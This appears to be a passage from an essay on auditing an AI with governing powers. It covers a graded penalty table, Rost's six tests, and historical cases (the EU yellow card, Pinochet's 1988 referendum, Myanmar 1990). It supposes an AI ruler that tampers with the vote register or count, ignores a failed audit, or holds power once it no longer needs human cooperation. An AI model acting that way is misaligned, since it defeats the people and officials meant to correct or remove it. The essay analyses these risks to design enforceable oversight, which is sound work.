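Failing the audit doesn't prove that a ruler is bad, because a good one will sometimes be unlucky. The penalties should therefore start small and grow with the evidence. Suppose the public will tolerate a miss rate of up to 10%, and the auditors hold 200 randomly drawn votes a year, 20 in each of ten fields such as housing and transport. The rules might look like this:

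| Result in one year | Consequence | Chance if the miss rate is 5% | Chance if it is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any miss | The refusal stands, and similar decisions go to a vote | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 13 to 19 misses in all | 400 votes the next year | 20% | 2% |
| 5 or more misses in one field | Elected officials take over that field | 2.5% | 85% |
| 20 or more misses in all | The mandate ends | 0.3% | 98% |

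The figures assume the same miss rate in every field. The third row gives the chance that at least one of the ten fields reaches five misses. A ruler that comfortably met the public's standard would face extra votes about one year in five but would hardly ever lose office. A ruler with a 15% miss rate would almost certainly lose office within a year.

The first row matters because the ruler may have based several decisions on the same bad guess. If voters refuse a parking charge in one town, the ruler has probably misjudged the charges it registered for other towns too. Extra votes on those charges would be targeted rather than chosen at random, so the auditors would leave them out of the miss rate.

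If investigators prove that the ruler interfered with the register, the draw or the count, its mandate should end regardless of the number of misses, because that number no longer measures how well the ruler predicts public consent.

### A ruler that ignores the result

All these consequences depend on somebody being able to impose them. Rost sets six tests for any AI with governing powers: whether it is legitimate, accountable and correctable, whether people can resist its power over them, whether it stays within its proper field, and whether the rest of government could survive its failure. He applies them to an AI that is far more capable than any human institution but has limited powers and a mandate that needs regular renewal. This AI fails at least four of the tests, even assuming it is trying to do its job.

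The safeguards on an AI far more capable than its overseers fail together, because every one depends on the overseers' ability to judge something they can't understand. A central bank's reasoning may also be hard to follow, but legislators can question its governors and replace them, so the other checks still work when one is weak.

The audit avoids part of this problem, because people can count votes without understanding the ruler's reasoning. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge the outcomes. But the audit doesn't ensure that people can enforce the result. As Rost points out, a formal right to override the AI is of little use if people can't exercise it in practice.

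His example of a weak check is the European Union's "yellow card". If national parliaments with a third of the votes object that a proposed law should be left to the member states, the European Commission has to review the proposal but may go ahead anyway. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to collective action, such as strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because national governments didn't support it, not because it accepted the objection. If an AI ruler could ignore a failed audit without serious consequences, the audit would be advisory too.

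One reply is that publishing a failed audit can still help people act together. Many officials might privately think the ruler has lost the public's support, but obey because they expect everyone else to. Once the result is published, each of them knows that the others know it too. In Chile in 1988, the dictator Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum on extending his rule, by about 56% to 44%. The head of the air force acknowledged the defeat before the government did, the other commanders refused to give Pinochet emergency powers, and he left the presidency in 1990. But a clear result isn't always enough. Myanmar's opposition won a large majority of seats in the 1990 election, and the army kept power anyway.

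Pinochet's commanders could put pressure on him because he needed them. Officials could put the same pressure on an AI ruler only while it depended on people to make payments, police the streets and keep its computers running. If machines under its control did all of that, it could keep ruling even if officials agreed to stop obeying.

While the ruler still depends on people's cooperation, a government could make its powers expire automatically. Its orders might be valid for three months at a time, and banks, courts and police would stop following them unless the auditors certified that the ruler was still within the limits. A ruler that failed the audit would then have to seize power openly to stay in office. That would make a refusal to leave easier to recognise and resist, but it wouldn't stop a ruler that no longer needed anyone's cooperation.
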